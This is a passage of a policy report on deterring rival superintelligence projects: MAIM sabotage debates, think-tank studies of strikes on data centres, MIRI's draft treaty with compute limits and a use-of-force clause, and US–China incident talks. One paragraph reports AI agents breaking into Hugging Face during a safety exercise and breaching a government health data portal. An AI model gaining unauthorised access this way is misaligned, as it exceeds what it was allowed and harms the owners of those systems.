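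Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility could lead to conflict, but say the problem comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. Governments would misjudge each other without MAIM, but a mistake does more harm when a government has promised to respond with sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja argue more convincingly that MAIM would encourage states to accept inspections, which would reduce the number of mistakes.

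Abecassis thinks it is circular for states to seek inspections by threatening to sabotage a rival's project if it crosses the line, because without inspections they can't tell whether it has. They could instead threaten something else, such as unrelated parts of the rival's economy, until it let inspectors in. He calls this unprecedented and expects states to resist it as blackmail. Iran's recent history also suggests that states would resist, because Iran shut inspectors out of its bombed nuclear sites while the threat of further strikes remained.

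### How much time would there be?

Even a government that saw the line being crossed would need time to respond. In MIRI's essay, Abecassis says that automated research might move too fast for a rival to identify it and act. He gives no figure, but Hendrycks and Khoja take him to mean days to weeks. They answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave plenty of time for sabotage. AI Frontiers mentions a much faster takeoff, lasting minutes, hours or days, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in 2014. Nobody has yet fully automated AI research, so both sides are relying on forecasts.

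Whether a response comes in time depends on how long the recursion takes. In the earlier training-run example, detection and decision took 60 days and the response another 15. A response on day 75 would come more than three months before the recursion ended if it took six months, but 45 days too late if it took one month.

MAIM's escalation ladder leaves a state less time to act, because a state that begins with mild sabotage must wait to see whether it works. Suppose each step takes 30 days. After 60 days of detection and decision, a six-month recursion leaves time for four steps, the last ending just as the rival finishes, while a 100-day recursion leaves time for only one. A state that expected to have little time would have to skip the mild steps that are supposed to make MAIM safer.

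Slow recursion causes a different problem. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that conditions for MAIM are best when progress is neither too fast nor too slow. If it is too fast, China may notice too late. If it is too slow, China may keep up or steal the American models, in which case the United States never gains a dominant lead and China has no need to attack.

As a fallback, Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that governments could use better monitoring to enforce an earlier line if automated research proves too close to superintelligence. Abecassis wants to start with an earlier line, limiting the making of advanced chips or the gathering of large numbers of them in data centres. Observers could check such limits more easily and would have longer to respond. But the trigger would then be preparatory conduct, and it would catch many projects that had nothing to do with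 superintelligence. Abecassis accepts that the world would wait longer for some of the benefits of AI.

### How likely is an attack?

Delaney breaks the MAIM prediction into three steps, taking the United States as the leader and China as the potential attacker:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 per cent).
- Given that, China takes action that delays American AI development by at least six months (60 per cent).
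- Given both, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent).

Multiplying these three probabilities gives about 25 per cent. The figures are personal judgements. Raising all three to 80 per cent would double the result to 51 per cent, while lowering them all to 50 per cent would halve it. The first two steps alone give 42 per cent, so Delaney thinks it quite likely that China would attempt serious sabotage if the United States were on course to build superintelligence alone.

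The 42 per cent figure covers all the actions on Delaney's list, not just missile strikes. They range from cyberattacks on training runs, through the assassination of leading researchers, to nuclear explosions high above the United States that would wreck electronics across the country. China would be far less likely to take the later steps. States already treat cyberattacks as fairly normal, whereas bombing a civilian AI project would be far outside current practice. Delaney thinks this could change if China and the United States were already fighting over Taiwan.

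In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) set out a framework of variables that make preventive war more or less likely, and applied it to three scenarios. They assumed rapid progress towards AGI and looked at its political effects. They concluded that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own AGI monopoly than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

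A state that already had AGI might attack a rival that was about to catch up. This reverses the usual picture of MAIM, in which a state that has fallen behind attacks the leader. The state with AGI would know from using the technology how valuable it was, and would probably have stronger forces. A state trying to prevent a monopoly would have to risk war over a technology whose military value nobody had yet seen. If Burdette and Demelash are right, governments should worry about the period after the first state builds AGI as well as the race before it.

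A decision to attack also depends on whether leaders believe AI can bring lasting dominance. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* disputes that it can. It argues that AI development has no single finish line and that competitors will copy whatever the leader achieves, and it points out that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. It also reports that China's lag in frontier models has shrunk from an estimated 12 to 14 months to two or three. These are good reasons to doubt that an ordinary lead would last, but they do not fully answer Hendrycks and Khoja, who think the capability gap could widen sharply once research is automated.

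American leaders might also dismiss a Chinese warning. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little. A threat to sabotage an AI project is a declared intention, so a rival may doubt it just as it may doubt a boast about winning the race. Minor sabotage would be more convincing than another warning, but it would start the conflict that the threat was meant to avoid.

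### Planning strikes on Chinese data centres

In August 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, brought the idea of strikes to a wider audience with *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), which imagines a world in which AGI is imminent or already exists. The paper recommends that American officials rehearse, in a simulated crisis, when and how they would intervene against a Chinese AGI project. It also says the United States should prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first.

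Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, led the report. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes passages describing options from physical infiltration and cyberattack to missiles and bombs. The report suggests that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" and calls physical attack the most dangerous option. Stokes was particularly worried that a surprise breakthrough might put China ahead. At an event about the report, he said the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence would justify such action.

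That last suggestion is sensible whether or not one supports strikes. Officials who decide in advance what would count as proof are less likely to lower the standard in a crisis. They might also discover that no evidence they could realistically obtain would meet it. TechRadar asks how anyone would verify that China had AGI, and CNAS itself warns that AGI's arrival may be neither sudden nor observable.

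Other findings in the CNAS report weaken the case for attacking. It says AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military power, and might fail. It also finds that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but does not guide AI work in China as it does in Silicon Valley. If both findings are right, China's aims would give little reason to attack, and the United States would have time to respond after a Chinese breakthrough.

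William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, thought it extremely reckless to strike data centres because of how China might one day use them. TechRadar asked why China would not be equally entitled to bomb American ones. Iran did hit Amazon data centres in the Gulf with missiles in March 2026, but it was already at war with the United States, so the attack offers very little evidence about whether a state would start a war to stop AI research.

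The reaction in China shows how such planning can look from outside. *Military strikes on China’s data centers?*, an editorial in the Communist Party newspaper Global Times, called the idea a dangerous delusion and compared it to terrorism. It stressed that Kurt Campbell, a co-founder of CNAS, later held a senior White House post, and warned that some of the report's ideas might enter government policy. A Chinese analyst could reasonably treat the report as some evidence of what future American officials might consider, although a think tank's report is not a government decision and the newspaper had an obvious interest in making Washington look aggressive. If the Pentagon then drew up lists of targets and Beijing found out, China would have much stronger evidence and a good reason to move or hide its data centres.

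#### Red lines for finished models

Another CNAS study, published two months earlier, uses the term "red lines" for something much milder. *Red Lines* (Remler 2026) argues that Washington pays too much attention to how far Chinese AI trails American AI, because a Chinese system that could run a cyber campaign on its own would threaten the United States even if an American system were better. The study recommends that the government instead judge Chinese systems by absolute thresholds, based on what they can already do.

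Remler recommends better testing and faster reporting, and no strikes. The Commerce Department would publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each advanced Chinese release. When he wrote, it had published only three, all weeks or months late. The Energy Department would run secret adversarial tests, and American officials would meet allies every month to share what they knew.

This approach relies on demonstrated capability, so it doesn't require guessing whether China is racing for AGI. But it begins only once a model exists, which would be too late if, as some fear, the first superintelligence gives its owner permanent control. Remler's examples also differ greatly in kind. A tester can try to reproduce an autonomous cyberattack, but locking developing countries into Chinese infrastructure is an economic outcome that depends on prices and sales. Although Remler proposes to measure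 capabilities, much of the danger he describes comes from what he believes the Communist Party intends to do with them.

### What exercises can and can't show

Since nobody has faced such a crisis, researchers use role-play to explore how officials might respond. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND's "Day After AGI" series of exercises in its account of a scenario named Two Moonshots. In each exercise, participants face an acute crisis for American national or economic security that is also a sign of where AI may be heading. Someone playing the president's national security adviser leads them in discussing what the crisis means. RAND says it runs the exercises to learn how the United States should prepare for and respond to AI developments.

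In two tabletop exercises, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, Abecassis saw American and Chinese teams commonly sabotage each other's projects in secret. The sabotage slowed both sides, but he had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development. He warns that his sample was small.

This is weak evidence about how well sabotage would work, because the people running a game decide how much damage an attack does. If the rules make a cyberattack delay a project by two months, players will learn that cyberattacks cause delay. The players' choices are more informative, and suggest that people under pressure readily turn to covert action and that a rival may tolerate it. Even so, players risk nothing, and an American playing a Chinese leader can only guess at how Beijing would see the crisis.

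Exercises are better at exposing gaps in a plan. A team may find that nobody has authority to order a cyberattack, or that its members mean different things by AGI. An exercise like the one CNAS recommends could also compare how officials respond to different types of evidence. Organisers could show every group the same satellite pictures of a data centre, and give half the groups a speech in which the rival's leader promises to build superintelligence. If the groups given the speech chose much harsher responses, that would suggest that a declared intention can change how officials respond even when the physical evidence is the same. A reliable result would require many groups, and it still wouldn't show how often real governments go to war.

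### Ways to avoid having to strike

A state that could survive a rival's success would have less reason to act early. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States prepare to withstand the transition to AGI, whichever course it takes, by making its AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter a rival's fast-changing AI weapons. The paper does not present the strategy as a way to win the race or slow it down.

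In the earlier cost model, resilience reduces the loss from a missed threat. Suppose it cuts that loss from 100 to 40 and the chance of timely detection is 0.3. An early response costing 10 would then be worthwhile only if the probability of a threat were above 32 per cent, up from 14 per cent. One costing 60 would not be worthwhile at any probability. The state could therefore wait for better evidence.

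Some kinds of resilience are safer than others. Protecting nuclear command systems from cyberattack makes it harder for a rival with superintelligence to disarm a country, which reduces the fear behind MAIM. Delaney notes that governments can keep these systems off outside networks, and that even a very capable AI would probably fail to disable every warhead. Protecting data centres removes a rival's chance to stop the project, so the rival may attack before the protection is complete. Resilience also offers little protection to anyone who fears that a developer will lose control of its own system, because everyone might then be harmed.

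*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance. It credits MAIM with starting a necessary debate, but assesses the dangers very differently and rejects a world in which great powers threaten preventive war to control AI. Each side would have to show that it was not seeking dominance, but Patell and Guest found that promises of restraint are hard to make believable.

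An agreement reached before anyone deploys such a system would avoid part of that difficulty. While neither country knows who will win, each has something to gain by limiting the other. Delaney suggests that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably also accept limits on its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown. CNAS reports that the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further discussions.

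Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt without a reliable way to detect and stop violations, and they think the threat of sabotage would bring governments to accept one. The threat might work if governments held it in reserve. If a government carried it out too soon, the other side would have a strong reason to hide its chips, and an agreement that depended on counting them would be much harder to reach.

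## How do proposed AI treaties set their triggers?

An agreement that depends on counting chips needs rules about which chips to count and what their owners may do with them. MIRI has drafted two versions of such rules. The first, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. MIRI's governance team revised it later that year in the paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

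Both versions define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that ability, so the triggers apply to things people can count or observe earlier, such as training runs, chips and research. The main limits are the same in both versions, but each version has different governments decide whether someone has crossed them.

| | Web draft | Paper |
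|---|---|---|
| Council | 15 states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council | The United States and China at first |
| Most council decisions | Majority vote | Consensus |
| Permission for a medium-sized training run | Automatic after 30 days, unless the agency asks for more time | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Inspection of a suspected site | Majority vote | Consensus |
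| Details of declared runs | The agency keeps them private unless it finds a violation | The technical body shares them with both countries |

MIRI's team says the smaller council reflects power, since no agreement could work without the United States and China, and both would want to check compliance themselves.

### Limits on training

Under MIRI's proposed treaty, each party would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations. For further training of a finished model, called post-training, the limit would be 10^23. MIRI chose this stricter limit mainly because developers have already published many large models, which nobody can withdraw, and it would stop people from making them much more capable. Anyone planning a run above 10^22 operations would have to report it first. Smaller runs would need no permission.

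These limits are low. The programme with 100,000 chips in the earlier examples would pass 10^24 operations about seven hours into its 100-day run. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded 10^24.

MIRI would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Training methods also keep improving, and the paper cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, within about four years a developer could match today's 10^24-operation model with a 10^22-operation run, which would not have to be reported. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods. If waiting would be dangerous, the head of the technical staff can lower the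 limits immediately for 30 days, so a run could become unlawful after it had started.

Under the reporting duty, developers must declare their intentions in a form that others can check. They must hand over their training code and an estimate of the total computation, and give officials supervised access to their data. Officials can ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model's behaviour worries them. Under the paper's proposal, developers may use only training methods from an approved list. A company that starts a training run of 10^23 operations without reporting it breaks the agreement, even if its model is harmless.

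Article II then removes most arguments about purpose by stating that work exceeding the training limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Nuclear safeguards treat unexplained removals of material in much the same way. A government could not excuse an illegal run by saying the model was for medical research, though it could have asked for an exemption beforehand. It is unclear whether the presumption covers an unreported run of 10^23 operations, which breaks a reporting duty but does not exceed the limit of 10^24.

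### What inspectors could tell apart

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe offer a way to predict where such rules will work. They classify technologies by how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, and by how deeply the technology is built into armed forces and the wider economy. If the uses look alike, inspectors need closer access to detect cheating. If the technology is also widespread, that access exposes more secrets unrelated to the treaty. Arms control is hardest when both problems occur.

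An AI agreement would have to separate permitted computing from forbidden computing, which is much easier for some kinds of conduct than others. The table draws on MIRI's assessments and measures computing power as MIRI does, in Nvidia H100 chips.

| Conduct | What inspectors could use | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Running a large data centre | Size, power use, sales records | Good above about 10,000 chips, uncertain near 1,000, poor below 100 |
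| Making advanced AI chips | Monitoring of a few specialised factories | Good, while few companies can make them |
| Training a new model instead of running an old one | Network traffic, power use, repeats of declared work | Fairly good at declared sites |
| Using an old model for AI research instead of customer service | The content of the work | Unclear |
| Inventing better training methods | Interviews, job records, whistleblowers | Poor for small groups |

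With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. Inspectors could therefore require slow cables, which would let a company serve its customers but make large-scale training impractical. They could also repeat some of an operator's declared work and check that the results matched.

A model that does AI research may use the same chips in much the same way as a model that answers customers' questions. This is a serious problem for those who, like the proponents of MAIM, want fully automated research to be the trigger. MIRI judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously speed up research enough to matter, so inspectors could concentrate on training. It warned that monitoring would become harder, and perhaps impossible, if models grew much more capable before an agreement began.

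The draft also faces the access problem that Vaynman and Volpe describe. Remote monitoring is not yet secure enough, and MIRI thinks ideal built-in controls might take two to five years to develop, so inspectors would have to visit the chips or have operators switch them off. Armed forces and intelligence agencies would object to foreign inspectors. The draft lets sensitive sites rely more on automatic checks, which MIRI concedes could look unfair. This would also give a government that wanted to cheat a reason to put its chips at those sites.

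Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would break the rule by accident. Sixteen of these chips would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24.

### An invented case

Suppose Ruritania, an invented country, has joined the agreement but has no seat on its council. Its president announces that it will build superintelligence within five years. Article I forbids parties to "seek to develop" superintelligence, so an official plan might itself be a breach. The speech, however, is only evidence that such a plan exists. Any party may ask Ruritania to explain, and Ruritania must acknowledge the question within 36 hours and clarify within five days. General international law gives states no such right to an answer.

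If the answer is unconvincing, the council can ask its technical staff for more documents and hold closed meetings. If it finds a violation, it can order extra monitoring, make Ruritania give up chips or call for sanctions. The speech alone should not justify force, because Article XII requires credible evidence that a country is doing forbidden work or "imminently intends to conduct" it, and something five years away is not imminent. But a party can act without a council confirming that reading.

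#### The chip purchase

Ruritania next orders 1,000 H100s from a company in another member country, for about $30 million at 2025 prices. The draft presumes that sales between parties are acceptable, so the speech might not stop this one. Ruritania must give 14 days' notice before anyone moves the chips. The web draft requires giving the agency a chance to watch the transfer, and the paper also requires the technical body to approve it.

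An order for chip-making machines would have no such presumption in its favour. Officials would have to assess the risk that Ruritania would divert the machines or leave the agreement, and the president's speech would count heavily against approval. MIRI is stricter about machines because AI chips are useful for only a few years, whereas a factory can go on producing them. Giving weight to a declared intention is sensible here, because refusing a sale does limited harm if the president was only boasting.

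#### The undeclared cluster

Ruritania's engineers then install the chips in an unmarked warehouse. This hidden preparation breaches MIRI's draft treaty whatever the chips are for, and so does leaving them off the register that each party must update every 90 days. In the Danube dams case, by contrast, Czechoslovakia could lawfully prepare by building its substitute project, as long as it did not divert the river.

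A party with credible information can request a challenge inspection. If the council approves it, Ruritania must open the warehouse within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The inspectors must be acceptable to both Ruritania and the requesting party, so the technical staff keep lists of approved names to avoid disputes when an inspection is due. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year unless the council changed the limit.

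The president's speech could make the difference between seizing the chips and only inspecting them. Article XII allows force against activities "aimed at" superintelligence that violate the rules on chips. The presumption about purpose does not yet apply, because Ruritania has not exceeded a training limit. A government that wanted to seize the chips would therefore need other evidence of their purpose, and the speech provides some. If a country had hidden the same chips without mentioning superintelligence, it could more plausibly claim to be protecting military secrets.

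#### The training run

Finally, Ruritania secretly starts a run of 3 × 10^24 operations. It breaks the agreement at once by failing to report the run. At the chip speeds MIRI assumes, the run passes the 10^24 limit on day 12 and finishes on day 35. Once the run passes the limit, the presumption applies, and accusers no longer need to cite the speech as evidence. Each party can then decide for itself whether force is necessary and proportionate.

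An inspection could still come in time. Suppose a whistleblower reports the run on day 10. If the other parties wait five days for an explanation, the council takes two days to vote and Ruritania opens the warehouse a day later, inspectors enter on day 18, with 17 days left. If the report came after day 27, inspectors would arrive too late. The draft also lets a party request an inspection immediately, which would save five days.

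Ruritania's training run is the same size as DeepSeek-V3's. With 2024 methods, it would produce a useful model that is nowhere near superintelligent. MIRI accepts such false alarms because nobody knows how much training would be dangerous, and better methods could produce a more powerful model from a run of this size. That is a reasonable basis for cutting off the power or taking away the chips, but a poor one for bombing the warehouse.

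### Who judges the evidence?

*Article XII* of If Anyone Builds It's proposed treaty lets any party take "protective actions", which range from cyberattacks and the seizure of chips to military strikes. These are a last resort, after sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. But a party may skip those steps in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", and almost any illegal training run is time-sensitive. The attacker must publish a statement naming its targets and its conditions for stopping, but may delay this for security reasons, and the council reviews the attack only afterwards.

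The obvious objection is that the country making the accusation also judges it. Suppose ten countries could strike Ruritania, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that a harmless project justifies a strike. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one attacks is about 40 per cent. Shared intelligence would make the mistakes overlap and lower that figure, but letting any one country act would still produce more false alarms than requiring most of them to agree.

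Reviewing an attack on a data centre afterwards does not undo the damage, though the prospect of a review might make an attacker more careful. In the web draft, a majority of the council could find that an attack was disproportionate and call for sanctions on the attacker. The paper instead has the council decide by consensus, so if the United States bombed Ruritania, the council could not condemn the attack without an American vote.

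Under the consensus rule, China or the United States could block a challenge inspection of a suspected hidden site on its own territory. Neither could block protective actions, because those need no vote. An American president who suspected China of hiding a data centre would therefore find it easier under the agreement to attack the site than to inspect it. The web draft's majority vote avoids this problem, although it would probably make both countries less willing to join.

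MIRI's researchers considered leaving force out of the text, as similar agreements often do, and letting states understand that it was possible. They made it explicit because they think the agreement depends on deterrence, and that deterrence works better when the consequences are clear. Writing the clause also let them restrict the use of force, for example by forbidding annexation and regime change. They acknowledge that no agreement can stop a country from doing what it thinks its security requires, but hope that deadlines of hours and days will persuade governments to wait for a ruling.

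These are good reasons for writing down what an attacker may target and when it must stop, but they don't show that each government should judge the evidence alone. Deterrence also depends on Ruritania's confidence that nobody will attack it if it complies, and it can't be very confident if any of ten governments may decide that it is lying. A better clause might require inspectors to try to enter a suspected site before anyone strikes it, and allow earlier action only if the host refuses or the run is about to finish. In the invented case, the parties would have had time to attempt an inspection on most days.

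Under Article XII, parties also agree not to treat "measured" protective actions as provocation. The country under attack would judge whether an action was measured, and it might well decide that it was not. A country that never joined the agreement would not have accepted any of these terms, and the draft's appeal to self-defence goes beyond settled law.

### Could enforcement be lighter?

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. If the technology would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race could provoke a war between great powers. The winner might also lose control of its system, or the concentration of power might undermine its own democracy. They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as it believes the others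 will too.

What an agreement has to do depends on how much a country gains by racing alone. Suppose each country gets 4 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A country then does better by holding back whenever it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Inspectors could provide that confidence without any threat of bombing. If racing alone were worth 5 instead, each country would do better by racing whatever it expected of the other, so the agreement would need penalties large enough to remove the gain.

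MIRI largely shares this view of what each side stands to gain or lose. It calls the race "lose-lose" and the incentive to cheat illusory. It wants force available because some governments or companies may wrongly believe that superintelligence would benefit them. The disagreement is therefore about how widely people will accept the danger. Lighter enforcement might be enough between two governments that both feared losing control, but one rival with enough chips and confidence that it could keep control could undo it. Belief in the danger can also fade after years without a disaster, or when a new president takes office.

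### When would the limits end?

MIRI's draft has no expiry date. The paper suggests that governments might lift the limits after years of success in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Governments might also want expert agreement that the methods work, strong controls on misuse and a single AI project under international monitoring. Two governments could easily disagree about whether they had met these conditions.

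Finke studies how a treaty could set conditions for raising its limit on training compute. None of the earlier arms control and environmental treaties in Finke's survey defines the success that would end it. A good condition would reflect the real risk even if companies tried to manipulate it. It would also be easy to verify and leave governments some control, and ideally it would have worked in an earlier treaty.

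It is hard to design a trigger for lifting limits on AI that is both easy to verify and closely tied to safety. A fixed date is very easy to verify but has no connection with safety, and developers could spend the final months preparing to race. Governments might instead wait for a long period without serious AI incidents. But someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident deliberately, and safe behaviour by existing models is weak evidence about much more capable ones. A panel of experts might judge the risk better, but governments may not want to let it make the final decision.

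Finke recommends a five-year agreement that sets limits and creates a new organisation to propose the conditions. These conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the limits for two more years or end them. This would give governments time to learn before they commit, but it would also give any party that wants the limits to lapse a reason to reject every proposal.

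#### Four months or twelve

Finke bases the four-month notice period for withdrawal on the time it takes to build a data centre. A country outside the agreement, previously far behind, might obtain enough chips for a run at the treaty limit and start building a data centre to house them. Members would want to leave the agreement in time to stay ahead. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale centre takes 12 months, but builders have completed a frontier facility in about four. If a member gives notice on the day construction starts, a four-month period ends just as the outsider's building is ready. A 12-month period could keep the member bound for another eight months.

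Under MIRI's proposed treaty, withdrawal takes twelve months, to protect the countries that stay. During that year, the departing country must remove or disable its large clusters and chip-making machines under supervision. Even after it leaves, other countries may use force if it works towards superintelligence.

The two periods rest on different assumptions about enforcement. Finke assumes that members cannot reliably stop an outsider and so may need to race it, whereas MIRI assumes that they can stop it with export controls, sanctions or force and so should have no need to leave. If MIRI is wrong about enforcement, its twelve-month period could hold cautious countries back while a reckless one finishes. If Finke's shorter period applied to a country that already had enough chips, the others would have only four months to respond before it could lawfully start a large training run.

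The notice period Finke's method produces also depends on the size of the limit. Four months' notice suits a limit near the scale of today's largest training runs. Ruritania could exceed MIRI's far lower limit with 1,000 chips in a warehouse, which might take weeks to set up, so the same method would give a notice period too short to protect anyone. Finke would include a right to leave only because outsiders might catch up, and would drop it if no outsider had a realistic chance of doing so.

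### The US–China incident channel

In September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a much more modest agreement with China to hold a regular dialogue and set up a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". This resembles an early stage of MIRI's plan, in which the two governments open secure channels and tell each other about major training runs before they ban any. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese version, which has almost the same wording but refers to "AI incidents". The White House said the two sides had agreed to use Trump's term, "super intelligence".

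Both versions refer to incidents, which suggests the channel is for things that have already gone wrong. But Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

Recent accidents suggest that unauthorised access by an AI agent is a likely trigger. Nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told Voice of America that one country might notify the other when an autonomous agent gained unauthorised access to computers there. Kyle Chan, now at the Brookings Institution, expected the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such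 as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

If every unauthorised login triggered a warning, officials might send so many that nobody read them carefully, but if only a hospital shutdown did, the victim would probably know about the attack before the warning arrived. Melanie Sisson of Brookings separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks the leaders themselves should hear quickly about anything that affects nuclear command systems.

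A government also has to learn of an incident before it can report it. Triolo said both countries would first need rules requiring their main AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments, and then an agreed threshold for telling the other side. They would probably also need technical staff to run the channel. Stephen Wu, an investment manager, asked in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who would staff each end of the line.

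Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, raised the problem of how Washington would convince Beijing that an intrusion by American AI agents into sensitive Chinese systems was not a deliberate attack. It is unclear how it would do so, and this problem matters most for false alarms. A message calling the intrusion an accident would do little to convince Beijing, since an attacker would send the same one. A warning that arrived before China had noticed the intrusion would be more convincing, because an attacker would rarely want to give up surprise. Sharing the agents' logs would help too, though this might reveal how the company's systems work.

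Shortly before the November round, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, again described the plan. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (Sputnik, 2026), a Russian state media report, he said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents. He also expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. Chan thought an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

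Trump and Xi met again in China in November, around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Trump has also declared that the United States opposes any form of "globalist regulation" of AI.

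The reported understanding is hard to use as a trigger. An officer is involved in the decision whether they approve a computer's list of targets in ten seconds or spend an hour checking it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. A foreign observer would find it very hard to tell whether they had.

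## Which AI laws apply to plans as well as finished models?

A government can learn much more about its own companies' plans than about a rival state's, because it can order the companies to answer. Several AI laws and rules use this power, requiring companies to report to the government or take on other duties because of their intentions or their forecasts about their own training runs. A company breaks these rules by hiding its plan or ignoring the duties that come with it, not by having the plan, so it has less reason to keep quiet than a rival state that expects sanctions for what it says.

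False alarms under these rules create little work for companies. When the US Commerce Department proposed such a rule in 2024, it thought at most 15 companies were large enough to qualify and the paperwork would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. Split equally among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or eight weeks of one employee's time. In the earlier cost model, raising the chance of timely detection from 0.3 to 0.8 cuts the expected cost of each real threat from 80.5 to 48. If a notice costing 0.1 achieved that, it would be worth requiring even if only one developer in 300 posed a real threat.

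### "Demonstrating an intent to develop"

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models. These are large, general AI models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons. Companies had to describe "any ongoing or planned activities" in training such models, how they protected the models from theft, and the results of safety tests. Until the department set its own technical conditions, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

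The order did not say how a company might demonstrate an intent. A chief executive's speech or a large chip order might have been enough. The temporary threshold also referred to any model that "was trained" with enough computation, which does not clearly cover a company that only intends to train one. The department still sent a compulsory survey in January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop such models.

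Its proposed rule of September 2024 replaced the vague phrase with a six-month window and numerical thresholds. An American company would have to notify the department if it "engages in, or plans, within six months, to engage in" a training run of more than 10^26 operations (Federal Register, 2024). The same would apply to acquiring a cluster of linked chips capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. The programme in the earlier examples has 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second. That puts it exactly at the second limit, so adding one more chip would make it subject to the rule before any training began.

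Companies would have to send notices every quarter, so one sent on 15 April would list everything the company planned to do up to 15 October. Officials would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. For the next seven quarters, if it had nothing to report, it would have to confirm that by email. This requirement would have left a company with three options: tell the truth, lie in writing or visibly miss a deadline. Japan, by contrast, could decline to answer in 1938 and leave three navies to interpret its silence.

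The fixed dates would have let a company nearly finish a run before reporting it. A company that already owned its chips might have decided on 16 April to start a 100-day run immediately. Its next notice would have been due on 15 July, ten days before the run ended, and its answers might not have arrived until mid-August. The rule would have worked better with a duty to report any new plan before acting on it, although few companies would plan so large a run that quickly, and most would already have reported the cluster.

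The department relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. The department's main stated purpose was to find out what AI the defence industry could depend on, and the government might then have acted to stimulate development. A company that reported an ambitious plan might therefore have received help, which made it easier to report honestly.

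President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had made the rule final. A later order, reprinted in the U.S. Code (*15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*), required officials to review everything that agencies had done under the old one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Executive Order 14409, from 2026, is meant to expand voluntary oversight of advanced models but does not require licences or advance approval.

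### Europe's two-week notice

The European Union's AI Act bases a notification duty partly on what a developer can foresee. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning that its advanced capabilities could do widespread harm, if its training uses more than 10^25 operations. *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the European Commission "without delay", and within two weeks after the condition "is met or it becomes known that it will be met".

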